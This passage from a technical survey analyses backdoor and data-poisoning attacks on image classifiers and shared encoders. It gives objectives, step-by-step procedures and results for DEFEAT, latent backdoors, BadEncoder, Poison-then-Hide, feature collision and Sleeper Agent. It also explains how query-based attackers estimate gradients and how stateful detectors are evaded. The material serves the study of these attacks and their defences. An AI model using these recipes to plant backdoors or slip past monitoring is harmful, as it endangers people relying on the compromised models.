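When a discriminator separates the two sets of feature vectors too easily, its output barely changes as the features move, so it gives the classifier little guidance. The Wasserstein distance still falls steadily as the sets approach each other, even before they overlap, because it measures the least work needed to turn one set into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. Doan, Lao and Li used a version of it in the Wasserstein Backdoor, presented in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021).

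The calculation is simple when each image is represented by a single number. Suppose three clean images have the values 1, 2 and 4, and three triggered images have the values 5, 2 and 3. Sorting the triggered values gives 2, 3 and 5, and pairing the two lists in order gives three gaps of 1. The average squared gap is 1, and no other pairing gives a smaller one. Vectors of hundreds of numbers can't be sorted this way, so finding the best pairing takes much more computation.

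The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by projecting all the vectors onto a line, which turns each into a single number, then sorting and pairing the numbers as above. It averages the result over many lines in different directions. The Wasserstein Backdoor uses a "distributional" variant that favours the directions in which the two sets differ most, because a difference confined to a few directions would otherwise almost vanish in the average.

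*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) sets out the attack as two linked optimisation problems. The trigger is T(x) = x + n(x), where a network n generates separate noise for each image. For a given classifier, the attacker trains n to minimise

L(f(T(x)), η(y)) + W(clean features, triggered features),

where W is the squared distance and η(y) is the label the attacker wants for a triggered image whose true class is y. The attacker trains the classifier to minimise

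α · L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(T(x)), η(y)),

where α and β are weights. In this formulation, the penalty belongs to the trigger's loss instead of the classifier's. The classifier learns from triggers whose features already blend in, and the trigger then adapts to the new classifier. Training n requires gradients that pass back through the classifier to the image, and the attacker also has to control the classifier's training.

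The choice of η affects how well the features can match. If η sends every triggered image to one class, the limit calculated above applies. If η moves each class to the next, as in one of the BadNets experiments on digits, the clean and triggered sets can contain all the classes in equal proportions, which removes that limit.

### Staying close to the same image without the trigger

Adversarial embedding and the Wasserstein Backdoor compare whole sets of images. DEFEAT, whose trigger is a single noise pattern φ added to every image, instead compares each triggered image with its own clean version. Zhao and colleagues also formulate their attack as two linked problems. For the current classifier, the attacker looks for the φ that minimises the sum over images of

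L(f(x + φ), t) + max(‖φ‖ − ε, 0).

The second term is zero as long as the size of the noise stays within a budget ε. The attacker trains the classifier to minimise

β₁ · Σ L(f(x), y) + β₂ · Σ [L(f(x + φ), t) + P(x)],

where the first sum covers the clean images, the second covers the images chosen for poisoning, and P(x) is the penalty on the internal representation. Zhao and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0.1.

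To calculate P(x), they attach small auxiliary classifiers to several intermediate layers. Each one averages every feature map at its layer to a single number and converts these numbers into class scores with one linear layer. The researchers train the auxiliary classifiers on clean images while keeping the main network fixed, and then fix the auxiliary classifiers too. If qₗ(x) denotes the scores at layer l, the penalty is the weighted sum over layers of the average of

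|qₗ(x) − qₗ(x + φ)|.

It is small when the intermediate layers still show the original class. For ResNet34, the auxiliary classifiers covered the last three blocks of layers.

The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Train a clean network and then its auxiliary classifiers.
2. Optimise φ against the current network.
3. Update the network's weights on clean and triggered images, including the penalty.
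4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for 20 rounds in the published experiments.

The network can satisfy the penalty and still carry out the attack, even at the last block of ResNet34. The auxiliary classifier there has the same form as the network's own final layer and takes the same features as input, but it must keep giving the original class while the final layer gives the target class. This is possible because the auxiliary classifier is fixed and computes only one score per class. With ten classes, the block's 512 averaged features can change in many ways without altering any of the ten scores, and the final layer can learn to respond to one of those changes. A low penalty therefore doesn't mean that the two feature vectors are close, and a detector that uses the full vectors could still find a difference.

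The table gives DEFEAT's results for ResNet34, with BadNets for comparison. The ImageNet tests used ten classes. Each attack used one poisoned image for every ten clean training images, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model | DEFEAT: clean accuracy | DEFEAT: attack success | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 92.25% | 99.98% | 91.73% | 99.86% |
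| GTSRB | 98.42% | 98.26% | 99.01% | 97.90% | 98.91% |
| ImageNet subset | 84.66% | 82.63% | 98.98% | 79.45% | 94.33% |

DEFEAT gains little in attack success on the two datasets of small images, where a simple patch already works almost every time. Its advantage in clean accuracy is clearest on ImageNet. Across all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, attack success was at least 98.76%, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. Lowering the poisoning ratio to 1% on GTSRB still gave an attack success of 93.66%.

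Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of poison and the noise budget but report no run without the penalty. Their results therefore show that a backdoor can be strong with the penalty in place, but not how much of the concealment comes from the penalty rather than the faint, optimised noise. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* combines the same two approaches, mixing triggered features with benign ones while changing fewer than 1% of an image's pixels.

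### Tying the trigger to a class the shared model does not have

In the attacks described so far, the victim uses the attacker's classifier as delivered. Latent backdoors target developers who adapt a shared model, the teacher, to a new task, as in the Swedish traffic-sign experiment. The adapted model, the student, has a new final layer. Often the developer freezes the earlier layers, keeping their weights fixed, and trains only the last one or two. An ordinary backdoor is poorly suited to this because it targets one of the teacher's classes, which the student may not have. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Regula Sub-rosa* by training the teacher to give triggered inputs the features of a class that only the student will have.

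For example, the teacher might recognise celebrities, and the target might be an employee of a company that plans to build its own face recognition system. The attacker needs some images of the target and a larger set of similar images of other people, and proceeds in five steps:

1. Replace the teacher's final layer and retrain the model on a task that includes the target.
2. Keep the weights fixed and compute a trigger pattern. It fills a square covering 4% of the image and brings the features of any image that carries it, at a chosen layer K, as close as possible to those of the target's images.
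3. Keep the trigger fixed and change the weights to bring these features still closer together.
4. Put the original final layer back, which removes the target from the list of classes.
5. Publish the teacher and recommend that users freeze at least the first K layers.

Step 3 uses the loss

L(f(x), y) + λ · D(g(T(x)), r),

where g is the network up to layer K, D is the mean squared difference and r is the average feature vector of the target's images. The common form's second classification loss is missing, because no layer that assigns labels will survive from this model into the student. If the student keeps layers 1 to K, its later layers receive nearly the same vector from a triggered image as from a genuine picture of the target. When the student learns to recognise the target from clean photographs, it therefore learns to misclassify triggered images as well. The victim completes the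 backdoor through ordinary training.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In the digit task, the teacher classified 0 to 4 and the student 5 to 9. In the traffic-sign task, the teacher classified German signs and the student American ones. The other two students, one for faces and one for irises, both came from a face recognition teacher.

| Student's task | Attack success, 3 to 50 target images | Attack success, one target image | Clean accuracy, infected teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
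|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The clean accuracy figures are for the attack with several target images. Yao and colleagues call the infected and clean versions comparable, but the face recognition student lost 5.6 percentage points, which a developer would notice if they had a clean teacher for comparison. Optimising the trigger was essential, as none of 100 random patterns achieved an attack success rate of 20% on traffic signs.

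The attack also worked when the target images came from a different source than the student's training data. It succeeded 100% of the time with smartphone photographs of American stop signs. For iris recognition, Yao and colleagues cropped the eyes from five online portraits of the target, and the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time against a student trained on new photographs of eight volunteers. A single teacher could hold backdoors for several politicians. Success stayed near 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

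The attack's main weakness is that it relies on frozen layers. In the face recognition test, Yao and colleagues placed the backdoor at layer 14 of 16, and attack success fell to 0% when the student's training changed any earlier layer. This is probably because training on the student's clean data keeps images of the target close together in the representation, but the data contains no triggered images, so training does not keep those near the target. Of the four defences the researchers tried, only tuning several layers in this way disrupted the attack without making the model impractical.

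Tuning more layers has a drawback for developers, who often adapt a teacher because they have little data. With the dataset held constant, clean accuracy fell as the student tuned more layers, which Yao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The developer also doesn't know which layer contains the backdoor. An attacker would prefer an early layer, but the optimisation usually failed there, partly because early layers in the face model produce about 25,000 values. Yao and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could use an earlier layer.

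### Encoders trained without labels

Many shared models now have no classes. A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Developers then train a classifier on its features. BadEncoder (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2022) extends the target-class reference to such encoders.

Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, restate its objective. Let g be the clean encoder, g′ the backdoored one and s the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker trains g′ to minimise

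−average of s(g′(T(x)), r) − λ · average of s(g′(x), g(x)),

where r combines the features of several reference images of the target class. Minimising the first term turns the features of triggered images towards the target. The second keeps the features of clean images close to those of the original encoder, replacing the classification loss, which would need labels. The trigger in BadEncoder is a visible patch, and Wang and colleagues cite an attack success rate of 99%.

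*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) notes that an attacker must control the encoder's training to give triggered inputs a chosen representation. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) distinguishes BadEncoder, which changes the encoder's weights directly, from attacks that poison the unlabelled images used to train it. *DEFUSE* (2026) describes two attackers. One can only poison the training data and knows only that the victim uses self-supervised learning. The other chooses the data, architecture and training procedure, then publishes the encoder or delivers it to a contractor.

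BadEncoder makes the features of triggered images resemble the target's, but it doesn't make them resemble those of clean images. Wang and colleagues plotted the features and found that triggered images formed a separate cluster. Later attacks try to prevent this, including a "distribution-preserving" attack by Tao and colleagues that *The Platonic Defense* lists. Wang and colleagues' own attack, DSBA, keeps BadEncoder's objective and adds a penalty for differences between the features of clean and triggered images in mean, variance and overall distribution shape. The attacker alternates between training the encoder and training a generator that makes a faint trigger for each image.

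Across nine pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets, DSBA's attack success ranged from 93.14% to 99.67%, and clean accuracy was never more than 2.5 percentage points below that of a classifier built on a clean encoder. Training took about ten hours on one A100 GPU, twice as long as for BadEncoder. A detector based on unusual features was no better than guessing against DSBA, classifying about 48% of images correctly, compared with about 97% against BadEncoder.

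It is less clear that the added penalty caused the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed it, attack success changed from 99.67% to 99.51% and clean accuracy from 84.15% to 84.16%, so the penalty has almost no effect on performance. But the other measures in that comparison cover only how similar the images look, not their features. The improvement could also come partly from the new triggers, which are much fainter than BadEncoder's patch.

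### When the victim retrains every layer

Latent backdoors fail when the victim changes the layers that hold them. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), an encoder attack, targets victims who retrain the whole model. The attacker simulates the victim's training instead of fixing the features at one layer and hoping that the layer survives. The attack's loss contains no penalty on the internal representation.

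The attacker collects a small set of images similar to those the victim will use and fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on them. The attacker then optimises one noise pattern so that the fine-tuned copies assign triggered images to the target class while the original model does not. This step needs no access to the victim's model because the copies substitute for it. Results were unreliable with a single copy and improved little beyond five.

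Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together, with two loss terms that keep its weights and outputs close to those of the original encoder. The attacker then suppresses the backdoor in a final round of training that penalises the model whenever the target class scores too high on a triggered image. After the attacker publishes the encoder, training on the victim's clean data reactivates the backdoor.

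In one test, Jin and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which the victim adapted to classify aerial photographs into 45 classes. The attack success rate was 0.01% when the model was released and 87.05% after the victim had retrained every layer, with a clean accuracy of 92.87%. Latent backdoors reached only 2.26% in the same setting, and the best of three other earlier attacks reached 22.40%. The researchers also ran their own procedure with a trigger optimised to match the target's features, as in latent backdoors. Retraining largely erased that backdoor, which suggests that matching features in the original model does little to help a backdoor survive changes to every layer.

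Joint training on the ordinary task also matters. During poisoning, the model learned the backdoor long before it learned to classify clean images. Jin and colleagues saved versions of the model at different points and found that those with higher clean accuracy tended to keep more of the backdoor after the victim's training, although the correlation was moderate (0.54). They suggest that the backdoor in those versions relies on the same features as the ordinary task, and that the victim's training preserves these features.

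They also report a stricter measure of success, which counts an image from another class only if adding the trigger changed the model's prediction to the target class. The two measures differ greatly when there are few classes. On tissue images labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", latent backdoors scored 57.02% by the usual measure and 1.89% by the stricter one, while *Poison-then-Hide* scored 91.94% and 71.81%.

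None of the attackers who target adapted models alters the victim's data or training, but they all depend on assumptions about the victim.

| Attack | What the attacker trains | What the attacker must anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoors | The shared teacher | A class in the student's task, and which layers the victim will freeze |
| BadEncoder and DSBA | The shared encoder | A class in the victim's task |
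| *Poison-then-Hide* | The shared encoder and simulated copies of the victim's model | The type of task and the target class, well enough to collect similar images |

Wang and colleagues say their attacker knows nothing about the downstream task, but the backdoor is useful only if that task includes the class shown in the reference images. *Poison-then-Hide* depends more heavily on guessing the victim's data well. When the attacker prepared with one collection of aerial photographs and the victim used another, the stricter success rate was 87.46% for ResNet50, but 48.91% for CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, and 39.74% for the self-supervised encoder DINOv2. In a separate test, a specialised defence detected and repaired all five backdoored CLIP models.

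The attack failed when the victim's training images differed more from those the backdoor was prepared for. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor for photographs of house numbers, where the stricter success rate was 45.22%. The rate fell to 0.04% when the victim instead trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have the same ten labels.

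## What gradients and control of training supply

The attackers in DFST, DEFEAT and latent backdoors trained the backdoored network themselves and could read all its weights, so they had no reason to ask which kind of access each step needs.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) claim in *Gradient Shaping* that earlier backdoor attacks, especially the stealthier ones, require more access or control than their own method, GRASP. A GRASP attacker supplies part of the training data and knows neither the rest of it nor the model's weights. The attacker adds training images that carry a noisy copy of the trigger and keep their correct label. The network then learns to respond only to a nearly exact trigger, which makes the trigger harder for a defender to reconstruct. According to Zhu and colleagues, some earlier attacks need control of the training process. Others use the victim model's feature space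 and so assume white-box access, and at least one needs control of the entire training dataset.

The papers that Zhu and colleagues cite, three for the white-box group and one for control of the dataset, do not support that claim. If it were right, somebody who can only contribute data would be largely unable to carry out feature-space attacks.

### What the cited attacks assume

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) assumes an attacker with total control of training, which is more than the ability to read weights. But the attacker builds the trigger without using the classifier, by drawing random shifts for the points of a 4 × 4 grid, scaling them, interpolating smoothly between them and clipping the result at the image border.

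Training control matters for a later refinement. Networks trained only on clean and warped images learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, so Neural Cleanse could expose them. Nguyen and Tran therefore also warped some images with randomly altered versions of the warping field and kept the correct labels. Their training program applies the real trigger to 10% of images and an altered one to 20%. A data contributor could supply such images as ordinary files, but would need to control almost a third of the dataset to match those proportions. They also could not draw new random warps for each pass through the data.

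In *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the victim trains the model and the attacker only poisons data. The trigger is a reflection like those in a window pane. To choose effective reflections, the attacker repeatedly poisons a dataset, trains their own model on it and counts how many validation images each reflection moves into the target class. This takes many training runs, but the selection uses only that model's predicted labels, and the dataset can differ from the victim's.

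The third paper in the white-box group is *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Its attacker controls a small part of the training data, and the victim trains a new model from scratch. The attack has the same aim as Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding, but instead of changing the training loss, it adds images that contain the trigger and keep their correct labels. These images stop the trigger alone from determining the class, so the network has to combine it with the image's ordinary content. The paper also weakens Zhu and colleagues' claim that GRASP was the first attempt to evade backdoor detection by poisoning alone, although the two methods target different detectors.

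The paper cited for control of the dataset is *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021). Its attacker alters no images or labels, and decides only which of them the training program receives and when. Training updates the weights after each small batch of images, using the batch's average gradient. The attacker therefore looks for a batch X of ordinary images that minimises

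‖∇L(P) − ∇L(X)‖,

where P is a poisoned batch and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If the two gradients are close, the ordinary images change the weights much as the poisoned ones would have.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91% of the time (± 13 points) when the attacker could compute the target model's loss directly. It worked 68% of the time (± 19) when the attacker relied on a substitute model, compared with 99% for a baseline that used altered images. White-box access probably helped, though the two ranges overlap, and the attack could succeed without it. The attacker handles every batch but need not know the dataset in advance, so this is better described as control of the training schedule than of the dataset.

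None of the three attacks in the white-box group needs to read the victim's weights to design its trigger.

### The missing factor in the chain rule

These examples use triggers that the attacker draws at random or picks from a collection. A trigger generator that the attacker trains against a classifier is a harder case. Let T be the generator, φ its weights and x′ = T(x) the triggered image. To train T, the attacker needs to know how the loss changes with φ, and the chain rule splits this into two factors:

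∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂φ).

The second factor describes how the generator's weights affect the pixels, and the attacker can compute it exactly because they own the generator. Only the first factor, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, depends on the classifier. It contains one number for each pixel value, however many weights the generator has. With white-box access, the attacker gets them all from a single backward pass through the classifier.

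Take an image with two pixels and a generator with one weight. Raising φ by 1 raises the first pixel by 1 and the second by 2. If ∂L/∂x′ is (−0.3, −0.1), then

∂L/∂φ = (−0.3 × 1) + (−0.1 × 2) = −0.5,

so the attacker should increase φ to lower the loss. They could have reached the same answer by submitting the image with φ slightly higher and then slightly lower, and comparing the losses. This direct test suits triggers with few adjustable numbers. A colour filter with twelve coefficients, like the purple shortcut in DFST, would take 24 queries per image. A deep generator usually has many more weights than an image has pixel values, so it is cheaper to estimate ∂L/∂x′ and let the chain rule do the rest.

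The same reasoning applies to DEFEAT's search for a noise pattern, because its loss depends only on the classifier's output and the size of the noise. It doesn't apply to DFST's feature injector, whose loss includes the activations of individual hidden neurons. If a service returns only class scores, the attacker can't measure how those activations change.

### Estimating the gradient by queries

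The most direct estimate changes one pixel value at a time. For pixel value i,

∂L/∂x′ᵢ ≈ [L(x′ + h·eᵢ) − L(x′ − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small step and eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. This is a central difference, and it takes two queries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. One-sided differences take about half as many but are less accurate.

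In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that estimating one full gradient for Inception-v3, a classifier that takes images 299 pixels wide and high, requires 536,406 evaluations of the model. At ten milliseconds each, a single step would take about an hour and a half. Their method instead updates a few values at a time, starting with the more important ones, and searches over smaller patterns. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it was about as effective as a leading white-box attack. The experiments tested adversarial examples, which are small changes that make an ordinary model misclassify a particular image, and did not involve backdoors.

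Another approach changes all the pixel values at once in a random direction u, whose entries come from a normal distribution. With q such directions, the estimate is the average of

u · [L(x′ + h·u) − L(x′ − h·u)] / 2h.

For small h, this estimate equals the true gradient on average and takes only 2q queries, but it is noisy. For an image with d values, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(q/(q + d)). For a 224 × 224 image and 50 directions (100 queries), that is about 0.018, so the two are almost at right angles. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 100,000 queries. Using few queries therefore helps only when the attacker can make progress with a very poor estimate, which is possible because the errors partly cancel over many steps.

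Reducing the number of values to explore helps more. An attacker who varies only a coarse 28 × 28 colour pattern and enlarges it to full size has 2,352 values to explore, and 50 directions give a similarity of about 0.14 to the best change such patterns allow. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack, QEBA, that also draws its noise from a smaller space.

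How many queries the attacker needs also depends on what the service returns:

- **Scores.** The attacker can compute the loss from the target class's probability. The service can interfere by rounding the scores or adding noise. Rounded to two decimals, 0.412 and 0.414 are the same number.
- **Labels.** A small change to an image usually leaves its label as it was, so the differences above are zero. Attackers instead find a point on the boundary between two classes and test which side its neighbours fall on. Each query then yields a single yes or no. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, put the cost of such attacks at up to tens of thousands of queries.
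- **Feature vectors.** The attacker can aim at any chosen feature vector z and reuse the same answers for a different z. But each pair of queries still tests only one direction in the image, so the gradient is no cheaper to estimate.

The published query counts are for one adversarial image at a time, whereas a trigger generator has to work on many. If training the generator takes 1,000 steps with 32 images each, and the attacker uses 100 queries per image to estimate a rough gradient, the total is 3.2 million queries. An attacker with the weights would get exact gradients from one forward and one backward pass through the classifier for each of the 32,000 images.

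### How services detect these queries

Estimating a gradient means submitting many near-copies of one image, which ordinary users have little reason to do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that a service keep a history of queries and look for these near-copies. Its detector compares each query with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and bans the account if the average distance is too small. An attacker can weaken this defense by opening several accounts.

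*Blacklight* (2020) closes this gap by comparing queries across all accounts. It first rounds pixel values coarsely, which removes many small changes. It then converts short segments of the image into hashes, which are codes that match when the rounded segments are identical, and keeps 50 hashes as a fingerprint. If a new fingerprint overlaps too much with a stored one, the service refuses to answer. In tests, Blacklight often detected attacks after a handful of queries, while the attacks needed several thousand to succeed.

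Better gradient estimates would not necessarily have helped the attackers. When simulated attacks received the exact gradient with every query, Blacklight still detected all of those based on one standard white-box method and 81% of those based on another.

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers could raise their success rate against Blacklight and three other detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% by adapting to these defences.

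A stricter threshold catches more of these attacks but also refuses more honest users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes part of the problem to comparing queries one pair at a time, since harmless queries, such as frames from a surveillance camera, can look alike. Lee and colleagues add a second test, which looks for the pattern left in the sequence of scores when an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. They expect no such pattern from harmless images that look similar.

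Their detector found every attack sequence in their main comparison, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%. The corresponding figures for existing detectors were 97% and 42%. They report that it also resists the 2023 adaptive attack. A 6% rate would still flag 60 of every 1,000 harmless sequences. Consecutive video frames also often change gradually, so their scores may be less independent than the method assumes. Blacklight also did well in its developers' tests, so independent attacks on the new detector would be more informative than its developers' own.

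These evaluations concern adversarial examples. A closer parallel to training a trigger generator is adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker learns a change to the inputs that makes a model perform a different task. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) conjectures that the 2019 detector would easily catch an attacker who does this through queries, because many of the queries are very similar. Training a generator from estimated gradients would also produce many similar queries. An attacker could instead use queries to train a copy of the model, but *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes similar detectors for that too.

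### Queries leave the weights unchanged

A penalty on the internal representation changes the weights θ at each training step:

θ ← θ − η · ∇[L + λD],

where η is the step size, D is the penalty, λ is its weight and the gradient is with respect to θ. No number of queries alters θ, and neither does reading it, so even white-box access is not enough for this kind of attack.

A data contributor influences L by choosing images and labels. But D typically compares a feature vector with a reference, and a class label cannot express that comparison. The correctly labelled triggered images that Qi and colleagues use push the network towards a less conspicuous representation without specifying what it should be, so the result depends on how the victim's training responds. If a service trains on images its users submit, a query can also change the model by becoming poisoned training data.

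### Poisoning comes before the victim's model

An attacker can't use the victim's finished model to design the poison for it, because the poison has to be in place before training starts. This is another reason to doubt Zhu and colleagues' white-box label for the attacks based on reflections and on correctly labelled triggers, since both rely on the victim to train on the poisoned data.

One exception is a model that its owner updates regularly. The attacker can query the version in service and use what they learn to poison the data for the next one. How useful this is depends on how much the two versions share. If the owner fine-tunes the old weights, many of the learned features may carry over. If the owner starts again from random weights, the old version is just another substitute model, and a neuron that mattered in it may have no counterpart in the new one. The backdoor also has to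 survive later updates, and *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (Li, 2023) studies how long backdoors last when the owner keeps fine-tuning the model, including after a single round of poisoning.

The attacker may also be able to observe training as it happens. In the black-box version of the data-ordering attack, the attacker uses the first pass through the data to record the images and to train a substitute on the same batches as the target. In tests of whether reordering could damage accuracy on CIFAR-10, the substitute was LeNet-5, a much weaker network than the target, ResNet-18, but its losses were close enough to the target's for the attack to work. This attacker needs code somewhere between the stored data and the training program, such as in the file system or the data loader.

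In federated learning, participants jointly train a model, each on their own data. Each participant usually receives the current weights in every round and could compute gradients from them. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless give federated learning as an example of their setting, where the attacker doesn't know the model's weights.

### Strict needs and conveniences

Exact gradients are convenient at every step but not required. An attacker who can measure a loss can estimate its gradient, although this may take too many measurements to be practical, and a detector may intervene. The attacker must be able to observe every quantity in the loss and, for some attacks, change how the target trains. In the table, a "relevant model" means the target itself, an earlier version of it or a substitute that behaves similarly enough.

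| Step | Strict need | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a warp, reflection or image style as the trigger | No access to the victim's model | A way to test candidates |
| Optimise a trigger against a classifier's output | Labels or scores from a relevant model | Exact gradients instead of many queries |
| Optimise a trigger towards a chosen feature vector | Feature vectors from a relevant model | Exact gradients instead of many queries |
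| Find and correct individual neurons, as in DFST | The activations of the model in training, and control of that training | Exact gradients for the feature injector |
| Impose a penalty on the internal representation | Training control | Nothing essential |
| Plant a backdoor in a model that somebody else trains | Influence over the training data or its order | Knowledge of an earlier version or of the training in progress |

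## Crafting poisoned data on a substitute model

An attacker who designs poisoned data on a substitute model gets exact gradients without any queries, but the attack depends on the victim's network responding to the poisoned images much as the substitute did. This is harder when the attacker keeps the trigger out of the training data, because the victim's network is never trained on the trigger.

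### Feature collision

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used a small coloured patch as the trigger, but none of their poisoned images contains it. The attacker chooses a source class, whose images the model should misclassify, and a target class. The poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and have the correct label. To make one, the attacker takes a target-class image b and a source image s, pastes the patch on s to get T(s), and looks for a change δ to b that minimises

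‖g(b + δ) − g(T(s))‖²,

where g is the feature extractor and no pixel value may change by more than a limit ε. To a person, b + δ still looks like b, but its features nearly match those of the patched source image. This is called feature collision.

Suppose the victim then trains a new final layer on top of g. That layer receives only feature vectors, so training it on b + δ has almost the same effect as training it on a patched source image with the target label. The attack therefore resembles BadNets, except that the false label is visible only in the features. Training shifts the layer's boundary to fit the poisoned images, and other patched source images end up on the target side too.

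A single collision would work only for one picture and one position of the patch. Saha and colleagues therefore optimise 100 poisoned images together:

1. Paste the patch at random positions on 100 random source images.
2. Pair each poisoned image with the patched image whose features are closest, using each patched image once.
3. Adjust the pixels of the poisoned images slightly to bring the paired features closer, and clip any change larger than ε.
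4. Repeat with new source images and positions, 5,000 times in the ImageNet tests.

Those tests used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and matched features at the second-to-last layer. The limit ε was 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the patch measured 30 × 30 pixels, less than 2% of the image. For each of ten random pairs of classes, the victim trained a two-class model on 800 clean images per class plus 100 poisoned images, so 5.9% of the training images were poisoned.

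Poisoning lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.3% to 98.2%, and on patched source images from 98.7% to 43.7%. With only two classes, every error on a source image is a prediction of the target class, so the attack success rate was about 56%. The same number of openly mislabelled images with a visible patch achieved about 58%, so hiding the trigger reduced the success rate only slightly. When the victim instead retrained the last layer of a 1,000-class model, the success rate was 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63% with 1,000.

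The victim in these tests starts from the same pretrained AlexNet as the attacker and freezes every layer except the last, so the attacker's "substitute" is an exact copy of the victim's feature extractor. This amounts to white-box access to most of the finished model, although the attacker gets it by downloading a public file.

Saha and colleagues also collided features at AlexNet's last convolutional layer and let the victim retrain all three layers above it. Attack success was about 35%, compared with 50% when the victim retrained only the final layer. The layers up to the collision stayed frozen in both cases, so the features still matched, and the test doesn't show what happens when those layers change.

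*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested that case by training networks from scratch on data poisoned in this way. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, attack success averaged 4.1% across three architectures. A change of 16 brightness levels can move an image far in the feature space of the network used to craft the change, but a new network has different weights. In the new network, the poisoned image may have the features of an ordinary target-class image, in which case the network learns nothing about the patch from it.

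### Gradient matching

Sleeper Agent keeps the hidden patch and the correct labels but replaces feature collision with gradient matching. The attacker wants training to lower the loss

L_adv = average of L(f(T(s)), t)

over images s of the source class, where t is the target class. The victim's training never computes this loss, because the data contains no patched images. The attacker therefore alters some target-class images so that ordinary training on them changes the weights in a similar way. The alterations minimise

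1 − cos(∇L_train, ∇L_adv),

where L_train is the average loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and both gradients are with respect to the substitute's weights. The value is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

If a model has two weights and ∇L_adv is (3, 4), a target-class image with gradient (4, −3) is no use to the attacker, because the cosine is 0. If a small change to the image's pixels turns its gradient into (4, 3), the cosine rises to 24/25 and the quantity above falls to 0.04. A training step on this correctly labelled image then moves the weights in almost the same direction as a step on a patched, mislabelled one. The data-ordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues also matches gradients, but it does so by selecting unaltered images.

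The match holds only for one set of weights, and the weights change throughout training. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the substitute on the poisoned data four times while optimising the images. They also select images that already have large gradients, since these affect training most. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and ResNet-18 as both substitute and victim, attack success was 34.0% without either step. Retraining alone raised it to 59.4%, image selection alone to 63.5%, and both together to 85.3%.

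The next table gives attack success when the architectures differ. Each column covers one type of victim, with a poisoning rate of 1% and the same pixel limit of 16.

| Substitute | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model of the victim's architecture, retrained four times | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
| One ResNet-18, retrained four times | – | 29.1% | 32.0% |
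| Four models, none of the victim's architecture | 63.1% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Six models, including the victim's architecture | 68.5% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

Crafting the poisoned data on a single substitute whose architecture differs from the victim's cuts the attack's success rate by more than half against MobileNet-V2 and VGG11. Using several different substitutes recovers part of that success, probably because a change that aligns the gradients of all of them is less likely to exploit a quirk of one. Transfer also depends on which architecture is the substitute and which is the victim. Poisoned data crafted on VGG11 achieved a 57.5% success rate against ResNet-18, while data crafted on ResNet-18 achieved 32.0% against VGG11.

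Souri and colleagues call their harder setting "black-box" because the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training settings. The attacker still trains the substitute on the victim's entire training set, including the images the attacker leaves unaltered. The table therefore shows how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker who already has the data.

On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training images gave attack success rates of 44% for ResNet-18 and 41% for MobileNet-V2 when the substitute had the same architecture as the target. Success varied widely between pairs of classes, from almost complete to very little.

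### A trigger made from the target class

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) requires far less of the victim's data. The attacker might be one person who supplies photographs of themselves to a face recognition project. This person has pictures of the target class and knows the general task, but does not know who else is in the dataset.

Instead of choosing a patch in advance, the attacker optimises the trigger itself, a noise pattern δ that covers the whole image. It minimises the sum, over images x of the target class, of

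L(f′(x + δ), t),

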